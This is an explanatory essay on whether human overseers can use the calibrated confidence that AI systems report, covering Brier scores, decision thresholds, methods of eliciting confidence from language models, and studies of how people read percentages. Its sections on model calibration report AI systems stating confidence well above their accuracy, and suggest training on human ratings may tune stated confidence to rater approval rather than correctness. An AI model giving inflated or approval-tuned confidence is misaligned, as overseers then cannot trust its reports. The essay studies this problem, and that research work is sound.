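# Can human overseers use the calibrated uncertainty that an AI system reports?

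## What a person must do to use a stated probability

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems on work they cannot easily judge unaided. Developers need this supervision during training, because human ratings shape what a system learns, and again once the system is in use and somebody has to decide whether to act on its output. Supervision gets harder as the systems improve. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of a person trying to grade a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Their more everyday example is a contract of several thousand pages drafted by an AI system, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. Google DeepMind, where they work, calls the field "amplified oversight". The older name, "scalable oversight", can also mean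 supervising a very large number of outputs, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

An overseer, meaning a person who must judge, approve or correct what an AI system produces, rarely has time to examine everything. Stated confidence can help the overseer choose what to examine. It is the probability an AI system gives that its own answer or prediction is correct, expressed as a number, a label or a phrase. Someone who can't tell a sound contract from a flawed one can still see that one came with a stated confidence of 95% and another with 60%, and spend more time on the second. Shah and colleagues expect uncertainty estimates to help decide which outputs a cheap monitoring system should pass to a more expensive one. How the system arrives at a probability, and whether that probability is accurate, are separate questions. Even if it is accurate,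 the overseer still has work to do before it can improve a decision.

### Calibration and resolution

Stated probabilities can be judged on calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match how often the claims are true. If it is perfect, 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% are true. It applies to a set of claims, because a single claim is either true or false. Resolution is how well the probabilities separate true claims from false ones. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. But the forecasts have no resolution, so they don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

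Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a way to grade weather forecasts that forecasters could not game. His paper *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) proposed what is now called the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Brier added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale ran from 0 to 2, but the usual version today runs from 0 to 1. Forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Those who state only 0% or 100% do worse, unless they are skilled enough to justify that certainty.

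Brier also warned that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies does not show that forecasts are useful, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0% or 100%. In one series of 85 forecasts, it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more. The forecasts were badly calibrated but still separated wetter occasions from drier ones, and Brier's remedy was for the forecaster to adjust the scale.

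The meteorologist Allan Murphy made the distinction exact in 1973 by splitting the score into parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Sort the forecasts into groups by the probability stated. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration error, which meteorologists call "reliability", is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Uncertainty, which no forecaster can change, is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, meaning how common something is in the relevant population before considering evidence about the particular case.

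Siegert's derivation compares three sets of forecasts: the ones issued, the same ones with each stated value replaced by the frequency observed for it, and a constant forecast of the base rate. Calibration error is how much worse the issued forecasts score than the corrected ones, and resolution is how much better the corrected ones score than the constant forecast. A person with records of past outcomes can therefore correct poor calibration afterwards, but no relabelling of the numbers can add resolution.

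### When checking pays

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The overseer can check it, which always incurs a loss of C and finds any error, or accept it, which incurs a loss of L only if the answer is wrong. The average loss from accepting is (1 − p)L, so checking is better when (1 − p)L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is below 1 − C/L. The value 1 − C/L is the decision threshold, the probability at which one action becomes better than another, given the losses from each kind of error.

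Other fields use the same rule. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014), written for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, advises taking precautions whenever the probability of damaging weather exceeds C/L. In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. Testing is worth its risks only when the probability of disease lies between them. An overseer may also have two thresholds, because some answers are so doubtful that they aren't worth the effort of checking.

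Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, 800 with a stated probability of 95% and 200 with a stated probability of 60%. Both figures are calibrated, so 40 answers in the first group and 80 in the second are wrong, 120 in all. Checking an answer costs $1 and finds any error in it, while an error that the overseer accepts costs $10. The threshold below which an answer is worth checking is therefore 1 − 1/10, or 90%.

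| What the overseer does | Checks | Errors accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Checks everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Checks only the 200 answers at 60% | 200 | 40 | 600 |

A system that says 88% for every answer, and is right exactly 88% of the time, is as well calibrated as the first. But 88% is below the threshold, so the overseer's best option is to check every answer, at a cost of 1,000. She could have worked that out from the overall error rate alone. The Brier scores are 0.086 for the first system and 0.1056 for the second, and the difference is entirely due to resolution.

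Palmer and Richardson measure the value of forecasts on a scale where 0 is the best result a person can get from the base rate alone and 1 is the result of following forecasts that are never wrong. With perfect forecasts, the overseer would check only the 120 bad answers, so her total would be 120, a saving of 880 over using the base rate. The first system brings her total to 600, a saving of 400, so it scores about 0.45 (400/880). The system that always reports 88% scores 0.

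The threshold depends on the overseer's costs. If an accepted error cost her 30 times as much as a check, her threshold would be nearly 97%, and she should check everything, even answers stated at 95%. If it cost twice as much as a check, the threshold would be 50%, and she should accept everything. This is the argument for reporting a probability instead of a simpler "trust this" or "check this" flag, which has somebody else's costs built into it. Palmer and Richardson compared the European centre's probability forecasts of rain in the summer of 2014 with its single best forecast. The probabilities were more valuable at every ratio of cost to loss. For users whose ratio was very high or very low, the single forecast was worse than relying on the base rate.

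The threshold minimises average cost, which may not suit AI overseers who have more reason to fear a ruinous total loss. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, analyses a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, where protection costs a tenth of the damage. Average losses are lowest when the warning system raises false alarms on 8% of harmless days, but the best rate for guarding against a very bad month is 23%. By the same reasoning, an overseer whose accepted errors could add up to a disaster should check more answers than the threshold implies.

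### Four steps from the number to the decision

To reach 600, the overseer has to know what the stated probability refers to, understand how large it is, combine it with other evidence and act at the right threshold. She can make a mistake at any of these steps even if the probability is accurate.

An overseer has to know what a stated percentage refers to, which can be unclear. For a long contract, 95% might be the chance that the whole document does what the client asked, or the chance that any given clause does. These are very different claims if the contract has a hundred clauses. The percentage also refers to a class of cases. It means that, on a particular kind of work, 95% of the answers the system marks 95% are right, so the overseer has to know that her own work is of that kind.

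A person must recognise how much stated probabilities differ, even when they may all seem to mean "probably right". If the probabilities are calibrated, answers at 60% are wrong eight times as often as answers at 95%. Although 95% and 99% look close, answers at 95% are wrong five times as often as answers at 99%.

The third step is needed because overseers usually have information the system lacks. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a person with no relevant information beyond what the model used needs only a calibrated probability, which she can compare directly with her threshold. If she does have more information, as a doctor may after talking to the patient, the probability is calibrated only with respect to what the model could take into account. Following it blindly can lead to worse decisions than relying on her own information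 would.

Suppose that, in the example, 100 of the 800 answers at 95% depend on a statute that changed last month, that the system could not have known about the change, and that these 100 include 30 of the group's 40 errors. The 95% label is still calibrated across the 800. But an overseer who has heard about the change knows that these answers are wrong 30% of the time. She checks them too, which adds 100 to the total but avoids 300 in errors, so the total falls from 600 to 400.

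Relying on knowledge she only imagines she has does similar harm. If half of the 200 doubtful answers look fine to her, and she accepts them without checking even though her impression carries no information, she saves 100 in checks but lets in 40 more errors, and the total rises to 900. So in the third step she must use her own evidence and also judge how much weight it deserves, including how much of it the system had already counted.

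Finally, the overseer must act on the probability. An overseer who understands what 60% means may still accept the answer because it is more likely right than wrong. Her threshold for accepting is then 50%, when it should be 90% given her costs, and using it throughout brings her total cost to 1,200. Another overseer, who expects blame for any error she misses, checks everything at a total cost of 1,000, as if the system had reported no confidence.

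### Why a correct number should do no harm

A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 supports the idea that the fault in such cases lies with how the number is used. Under the theorem, a person who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing, and she expects to do better unless the same action would be best whatever she observed. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its forerunners.

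Choosing the best action for each piece of evidence cannot give a worse total than choosing one action for all of them. For the 800 answers at 95%, accepting gives a loss of 400 and checking a loss of 800. For the 200 at 60%, accepting gives a loss of 800 and checking a loss of 200. Choosing the action with the smaller loss in each group gives a total of 600. An overseer without the numbers has to treat both groups alike, and the better of her two policies gives a loss of 1,000. With the system that always says 88%, there is only one group, so the number neither helps nor harms her.

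Good's result concerns what a person expects given her own beliefs, which may be mistaken. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson addressed a version of this problem in 1931. If the probabilities that guide a series of bets match the actual frequencies, a bettor with more evidence ends up with at least as much as one with less, whatever she expected. Calibrated probabilities meet that condition, but the guarantee holds only over a run of cases. The 40 wrong answers that the ideal overseer accepts at 95% are bad luck, and she would be right to accept answers like them again.

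Real people can be judged against an ideal reasoner. The most a stated probability can help is the amount by which it lowers the ideal reasoner's expected loss. If people do worse with a calibrated probability than without one, and reading it took no time or attention they needed elsewhere, they have made a mistake in at least one of the four steps.

Studies of AI advice have often used a cruder standard, which counts following wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. By that standard, even the ideal overseer over-relies 40 times. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures people against the ideal reasoner and divides the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI system too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. In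 the example of the 1,000 answers, an overseer who accepts everything has only reliance loss. One who checks 200 answers at random accepts the right share but still has a total loss of 1,160, and all of the excess over the ideal overseer's loss is discrimination loss. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments this way, they found sources of loss that the original interpretations had not accounted for. Their split is coarser than the four steps, but it helps to locate the problem. For example, a person who understands the numbers but consistently applies the wrong threshold will show only reliance loss.

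Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's theorem assumes a reasoner is certain she will update correctly on what she learns. Someone at a racetrack who suspects that a charming stranger's tips would sway her more than they should can rationally refuse to listen, even though the tips are free. Neth also notes, citing a later paper by Good, that the argument fails when one person decides whether another should receive the information. A designer who chooses whether to show overseers a confidence figure is in that position. Whether the overseers will take the four steps correctly is an empirical question that the theorem cannot settle.

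### Reading each number, or setting a cutoff once

Some designs don't require an overseer to read each probability. In routing by confidence, a person chooses a cutoff in advance, and a fixed rule then accepts the AI system's answers above that confidence level and sends the rest to people. Jain and colleagues did this with the ratings of an AI fact-checker.

Whoever sets the cutoff still has to know what the probability refers to and choose the right value. But she can do this ahead of time, with the costs written down and a record of past answers to test the rule on. She doesn't need an intuitive sense of the difference between 60% and 95%, because a program compares each probability with the cutoff. In the example, she doesn't even need a precise cutoff, because any value between 60% and 95% produces the same decisions and the same cost of 600.

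The designer gives up the third step. Nobody who has heard about the changed statute looks at the 100 answers that depend on it, so the cost stays at 600 when it could have been 400. A badly placed cutoff also causes the same mistake in every case. A cutoff of 97% sends all 1,000 answers to people, and one of 50% sends none. People still have to judge the 200 doubtful answers. The example assumed that a check finds any error, but real checkers miss some, and the designer has to decide again whether they should see the stated probability.

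## How AI systems state their confidence, and how far it can be trusted

The overseer in the example started with calibrated probabilities. A real overseer usually gets her probabilities from a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually get a probability from such a model in one of four ways, each of which measures something different.

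### Four ways to get a number

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask the model to answer each multiple-choice question with a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explain that 100 means certainty and 25 means a random guess among four options. This adds a few words of output and works on any model, including those whose inner workings a company keeps private. But the number is generated as text like the rest of the answer, so the wording of the request or the way people write percentages may influence it. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that on one test chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, while reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did so in 61%.

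A developer can also read the probabilities of the output words. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. When a model has to choose between answers A and B, *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) rescales the probabilities of the two letters to add up to 1 and takes the larger as the confidence. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway, but many companies don't release them. This confidence also measures only how likely the model was to write that letter. If the model has already written "so the answer must be A" in its reasoning, the letter A is nearly certain to follow, even if the reasoning was weak. A longer answer has no single token to read, so one workaround, known as P(True), is to show the model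 its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the reply "true".

Sampling relies on the randomness in a model's output. Tian and colleagues ask a model the same question ten times and take the share of replies that match the most common one as its confidence, so seven matching replies give 70%. This takes ten times as much computation, and open-ended questions also require a way to judge which replies mean the same thing. Sampling measures consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer all ten times gets a confidence of 100%.

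The most elaborate method is to train a separate reader on the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) do this in *Calibrating LLM Judges* for models that judge which of two responses is better. For each judgement, they record the model's internal state at the last token and whether the judgement was right. They then fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those internal numbers, by minimising the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probe's output and the correct value (1 for right judgements, 0 for wrong ones). The judge doesn't change, and once the probe is trained, each estimate takes about a tenth of the computing that sampling does. But the developer needs access to the internal states and many judgements already marked right or wrong. Radharapu and colleagues used about 23,000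 labelled comparisons.

### Which method works best

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) compared several methods of estimating confidence on 685,000 answers to science and mathematics questions, from models whose internals are public. Agreement between repeated answers to the same question matched correctness best. The confidence that instruction-tuned models stated when asked had no meaningful relation to whether they were right, though some reasoning models did better. Instruction tuning also tended to push nearly all the token probability onto one option, so token probabilities do little to distinguish a sure answer from a doubtful one.

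Sampling has done less well when models act as judges. Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses in which one is correct and the other subtly wrong. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the absolute gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. GPT-4o was right on half the pairs. Its calibration error was 39 points when it was asked to state its confidence, 45 when confidence was taken from token probabilities, and 47 when it was estimated by sampling. The two most accurate models were right about 77% of the time and had errors of about 12 points when asked to state their confidence.

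Probes did better than asking or sampling on two of three tests. For a judge built on Meta's Llama 70B, Radharapu and colleagues report a calibration error of 13 points from asking, 21 from sampling and 2.5 from the probe on new comparisons of the kind the probe had trained on. On JudgeBench, which was new to the probe, the error was 14.5 points from asking, 24 from sampling and 7.7 from the probe. On RewardBench, an easier test, asking did better than the probe, with an error of 4.5 points against 6.7. The probe's estimates were too cautious there, while a model that habitually states high confidence looks well calibrated on any test where nearly all its answers are right.

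A broader comparison, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, had less encouraging results. It tested more than ten ways of reading confidence from reasoning models' internal states, on medical, legal, financial and other problems. It measured calibration and AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The best AUROC was 0.672, the lowest calibration error was about 15 points, and no method was best on both measures.

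### How well current models do

Most recent tests ask the model how confident it is, because this is the only one of the four methods that takes little compute and works with every model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random and reported 25% confidence every time would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. Gemini answered 83% of the questions correctly and Claude 76%,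 so Claude must have matched Gemini's score by reporting confidence that better tracked whether its answers were right.

Newer models have since replaced these, and how well their confidence matches their accuracy depends heavily on the task. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to spot AI-generated portraits, its average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy (*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, 2026). On a question-answering test for AI agents, it stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, 2026). When it had to tell which answer a seventeen-year-old had written, its confidence had no detectable relation to whether it was right (*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, 2026).

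The largest gap comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had the Ultra version of the same model list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and give a probability for each. For the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average probability was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. The probabilities still had some resolution. The model settled four of the 17 problems it had put at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use those probabilities to decide which problems to try first, but not whether an attempt was worth the expense.

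AI systems can also be underconfident. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested how well models identify an author from a single text. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time with an average confidence of 17.5%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time with an average confidence of 43%. Calibration depends on the model, but it may depend more on the task. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested specialised judge models on finding errors in AI-written text, and found that the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model 15%.

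Much of the effect of the task comes from its difficulty. Michael and colleagues tested 11 somewhat older models, whose stated confidence averaged 88% and whose answers were right 79% of the time. To vary difficulty alone, they asked the models to predict how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and to estimate the chance that the prediction was within a set number of years of the truth. They took the real chances from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' stated chance was 34% when the real chance was under 10%. For a margin of 20 years, it was 80.5% when the real chance was 92%. People show the same pattern. Confidence that changes too little with difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

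Reasoning seems to improve models' calibration. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons.

### Commitment to an answer

Stated confidence may also not be an estimate of correctness at all. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models in two stages. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it was shown its answer again and had to either commit to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or reply "I don't know". The model had no information about this second stage when it gave the rating. Across 46 combinations of model, questions and format, the rating predicted whether the model would commit better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average.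 Token probabilities, which Kumaran calibrated before the comparison, showed no reliable gap.

If a model commits whenever its confidence passes some cutoff, its rating will predict commitment better than truth, even if the rating contains only evidence about the truth. To test for this, Kumaran took the four non-reasoning models and removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted commitment, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. The evidence is weaker for reasoning models, because their token probabilities are a poorer guide to correctness. Stated confidence identified correct answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

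If Kumaran is right, a stated 90% partly indicates that the model will stand by its answer, which is much less useful to an overseer than the chance that the answer is right. Relabelling the numbers can't fix this, because they lack resolution.

### Corrections that may not carry over

Calibration is easier to repair. One common correction, temperature scaling, takes the log-odds of a stated probability p, log(p/(1 − p)), and divides it by a constant chosen to fit past outcomes. With a constant of 2, a stated 95% becomes 81% and a stated 60% becomes 55%. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, so it can also shift all the probabilities up or down.

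*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. It used 13 judge models and eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, summaries and computer code, for a total of 1,176 transfers. In the main set of 448, which used eight small judges, a Platt correction from another task made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling made it worse in 13% and improved it by 0.147 on average, probably because the raw confidence scores were so overconfident that shrinking them helped on almost any task. Fitting the temperature on 16 labelled answers from the new task worked best, improving the score by 0.171 on average and making it worse in 9% of cases.

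Better judges had less to gain from correction. With four larger models, the borrowed Platt correction made the confidence estimates worse in 55% of cases. Each task had only 40 questions, so the individual results are noisy, but they suggest fairly clearly that a few checked answers from the task at hand are more useful than a correction from elsewhere.

### A calibrated pool can hide a bad subgroup

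Even a system that is calibrated on the right task may be badly miscalibrated on part of it. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, each with 90% confidence. It gets 95% of the 900 answers on familiar topics right, but only 45% of the 100 on unfamiliar topics. That makes 855 + 45 = 900 right answers, so the system is perfectly calibrated overall, but its stated confidence is slightly too low on familiar topics and far too high on unfamiliar ones.

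At the earlier costs of $1 for a check and $10 for an accepted error, an overseer who sees only "90%" is exactly at her threshold for checking, so she loses $1,000 whether she accepts every answer or checks every answer. If she could tell the two groups apart, she would accept the familiar answers, losing $450, and check the unfamiliar ones for $100, for a total loss of $550. The pool's calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If half of them came from the unfamiliar group, only 70% of the answers marked 90% would be right.

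*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* reports that on one type of error, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna was right less than half the time at every stated confidence from 55% to 95%. Across the whole test, the model was overconfident by only 18 points on average. An overseer who knew only that average would not have known how unreliable the answers marked 95% were on this type of error.

The obvious remedy is to check subgroups separately, but this takes many labelled answers. Wang (2026) points out in *The Verification Tax* that checking a group that makes up 5% of cases takes 20 times as many labelled answers as checking the whole population, if the checker samples at random. Rare errors add to the difficulty. If a system errs once in 1,000 answers, a sample of 100 will usually contain no errors, so it can't show whether the system should have said 99% or 99.9%.

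### What rewards do to the number

Part of the trouble may come from training. The Brier score is a "proper scoring rule", the name for any score that rewards honest probabilities. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on what the model states, and it is zero when q equals p. Stating 100% when the chance is 70% adds 0.09 to the average score. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies this to training and proves that a version of the Brier score for stated confidence is lowest when a model puts all its probability on the available number closest to its true chance of being right.

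Training on human ratings may push a model's stated confidence up, whether or not its answers are right. A rater who can't tell whether an answer is right may prefer the one that sounds sure, in which case a higher number earns at least as much approval whatever the true chance is. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. Müller and colleagues found that token probabilities narrowed after instruction tuning, which is consistent with this explanation, but the companies don't disclose enough about their training to settle the cause.

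A proper scoring rule also depends on accurate verdicts. If raters approve 80% of a certain kind of answer when only 60% are correct, a model that minimises its Brier score against their verdicts will learn to state 80% confidence in those answers, which is calibrated to approval rather than correctness.

### Work that nobody can check

Every result so far comes from tasks where researchers could check the answer. They used answer keys, life tables or, for the conjectures, computer-checked proofs, or they waited for the outcome. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 prediction-market questions that were resolved after the models' training had ended, and found all five overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) used only coding tasks, where a program either passes its tests or fails, and notes that much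 scientific work has no clear ground truth.

Without further assumptions, no analysis of a model's output can show how accurate its stated confidence is on a new kind of question. Afrin and Shihab prove this by imagining two worlds in which the questions, answers and stated confidence are identical, but 25% of the answers are right in one world and 75% in the other. If nobody has marked any of the answers, any method of correcting the stated confidence must give the same result in both worlds, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them. Wang applies similar reasoning to measuring calibration and concludes that asking a second AI system to do it doesn't help. That may be too strong, since a second system that could work out the right answers could mark them, but somebody would then have to know how often the second system was right.

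Overseers most need an AI system's stated confidence on work they can't check, such as a contract too long for any lawyer to verify. They have to assume that calibration measured on shorter contracts carries over to the long one. The evidence on difficulty suggests that this assumption is likely to fail through overconfidence, because the models lowered their confidence too little as the questions got harder. Developers can measure how fast the gap between confidence and accuracy grows on the hardest contracts that lawyers can still check, but they have to extrapolate to longer ones.

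## What people take a percentage to mean, and whether it helps them decide

Suppose a developer has solved these problems, and the "70%" an overseer sees is calibrated for her task. Weather forecasting offers the most evidence on how people interpret and use such a number. Forecasters in the United States have given the public a percentage chance of rain since 1965, and psychologists have had decades to study what people think it means.

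### A 30% chance of what?

In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, at least a little rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this reading from a list of three. In the European cities only a fifth to a third did, and people there most often called it the worst of the three. Their preferred reading was that it would rain tomorrow for 30% of the time, and their second choice was that it would rain in 30% of the region. When explaining the forecast in their own words, several people in New York and Berlin said that three out of ten meteorologists expect rain, and some in Amsterdam thought the number described how much would fall.

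People who mistakenly take a 30% chance of rain to mean that it will rain for 30% of the day, or over 30% of the region, think rain is certain and wonder only when or where it will fall. Meteorologists mean that it may not rain at all.

Most people correctly restated 30% as three in ten or as odds of seven to three against. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the misunderstanding to a missing reference class, the set of cases the percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. He learned this only after he changed his wording.

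Familiarity with percentage forecasts did little to reduce the confusion about rain. Amsterdam had had such forecasts since 1975 and the Athens media did not use them at all, yet neither city had a majority who chose the correct interpretation. The share of their lives that people had spent with such forecasts correlated only weakly (0.2) with choosing it. The Dutch weather institute may have added to the confusion, because its website described the same percentages both as the forecaster's certainty and as the number of regions that would get rain.

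Some of the errors may come from how researchers worded the question. Mylne (2023), in *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, a review for Britain's Met Office, reports Juanchich and Sirota's objection that the "correct" answer in these studies was cumbersome. When they offered "X% of simulations predict rain in the forecast area" instead, the vast majority chose correctly. Modern forecasters do run a weather model many times and count the runs that produce rain, so the people who spoke of three meteorologists in ten were closer to the truth than they seem. But that describes how forecasters arrive at the percentage, and an overseer needs to know how often predictions given that percentage come true. The same applies to a confidence figure that comes from sampling a language model's replies.

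The misreadings also hardly affected what people said they would do. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked at what chance of rain they would take an umbrella on an errand of about an hour. The average was 56% for people with the correct reading, 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to the region. These averages may be so close because someone out for an hour at one place has roughly a 30% chance of getting wet whether it rains for 30% of the day or over 30% of the region. The reading would matter more to someone planning a day-long outdoor wedding, who could accept a 30% risk of rain but not certain rain for several hours.

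A short explanation can help people understand a percentage chance of rain. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest adding a note to the forecast that the percentage does not refer to how long, where or how much it will rain. Mylne describes an experiment by Susan Joslyn and colleagues in which people made significantly fewer errors when they were given the chance of no rain as well as the chance of rain, presumably because this reminded them that the day might stay dry.

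### What chatbot users read into a confidence figure

People are just as unsure what an AI system's percentage refers to. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs that stated a confidence with their answers. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between readings during a single interview.

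Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is, but the differences matter more here than they do when someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose a chatbot's answer about a medicine makes 20 statements and gives 85% confidence. If that is the chance that the whole answer is right, there is a 15% risk of at least one error, and the reader has to decide whether that justifies a check. A reader who takes it as the share of statements that are right will expect three errors and look for them. Someone who thinks it measures how closely the answer follows a source will want to know how good the source is, and someone who thinks the chatbot has already checked the answer won't check it.

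Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right for some people and wrong for others. Many also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which could be a percentage (85% or 30%), a label or a hedged sentence. People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77, and those shown with low confidence averaged 3.62. The gap between right and wrong answers was almost the same, 3.77 against 3.62, so confidence signals and correctness both had only a small effect on ratings. Percentages had no detectably stronger effect than labels or hedged sentences.

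Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator they had seen no longer affected their trust in the chatbot. Their trust then depended mainly on correctness, and differed by nearly two standard deviations between right and wrong answers. This is mostly reasonable, because a person who knows that an answer is wrong learns nothing more about it from the 85% beside it. The number should still affect her opinion of the chatbot, since a confidence of 30% would have warned her that the answer might be wrong. Trust did fall somewhat further among people who had seen high confidence.

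The experiment is weak evidence about whether a calibrated number would help. Each person judged a single answer and had no decision to make, and the researchers paired high and low confidence with right and wrong answers alike, so confidence was unrelated to accuracy. But participants could not have known this, and a fall from 85% to 30% should have changed their judgments more than it did. What people say they want is also a poor guide to what they use. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health or medical advice, yet asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among their least common ways of checking an answer.

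### "Very likely" and other phrases

A system can say "probably" or "almost certainly" instead of giving a percentage, but these words are ambiguous too. LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites evidence that readers take "probable" to mean anything from about 50% to 95%, and "possible" to mean almost any probability. An overseer who accepts answers only above 90% can't tell whether "probable" meets her threshold.

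The seriousness of an event also affects how likely readers think it is. Mylne gives the example of someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% and a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%. Writers may make a similar adjustment. Mylne says most people would call a 10% chance of a shower low, but might call a 10% chance of a hurricane very high because hurricanes are rare and destructive. If the writer picks a stronger phrase because the event is serious and the reader then raises their estimate for the same reason, the two adjustments add up.

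The way a number is written can also change how people judge a risk. LeClerc describes a study in which clinicians thought a psychiatric patient was more likely to become violent when they read that 10 out of 100 such patients do so than when they read that the patient had a 10% chance. In another study, people rated a cancer that "kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people" as riskier than one that "kills 24.14 out of 100", although the second is nearly twice as deadly. Readers who make these errors can still look at the number again and correct them. Weather forecasters are usually advised to give words and numbers together, as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% chance)", because people who are less comfortable with numbers rely more on the words.

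When a language model chooses the phrase, there is a further difficulty, because the model may not use it as people do. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined earlier surveys into a table of what 115 such phrases mean to people. They then worked out what the phrases were worth when a model used them, by giving each phrase the value that best predicted whether the model's answers were right. These are some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of science questions:

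| Phrase | Meaning to people | Fitted value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "confident" | 90% | 84% |
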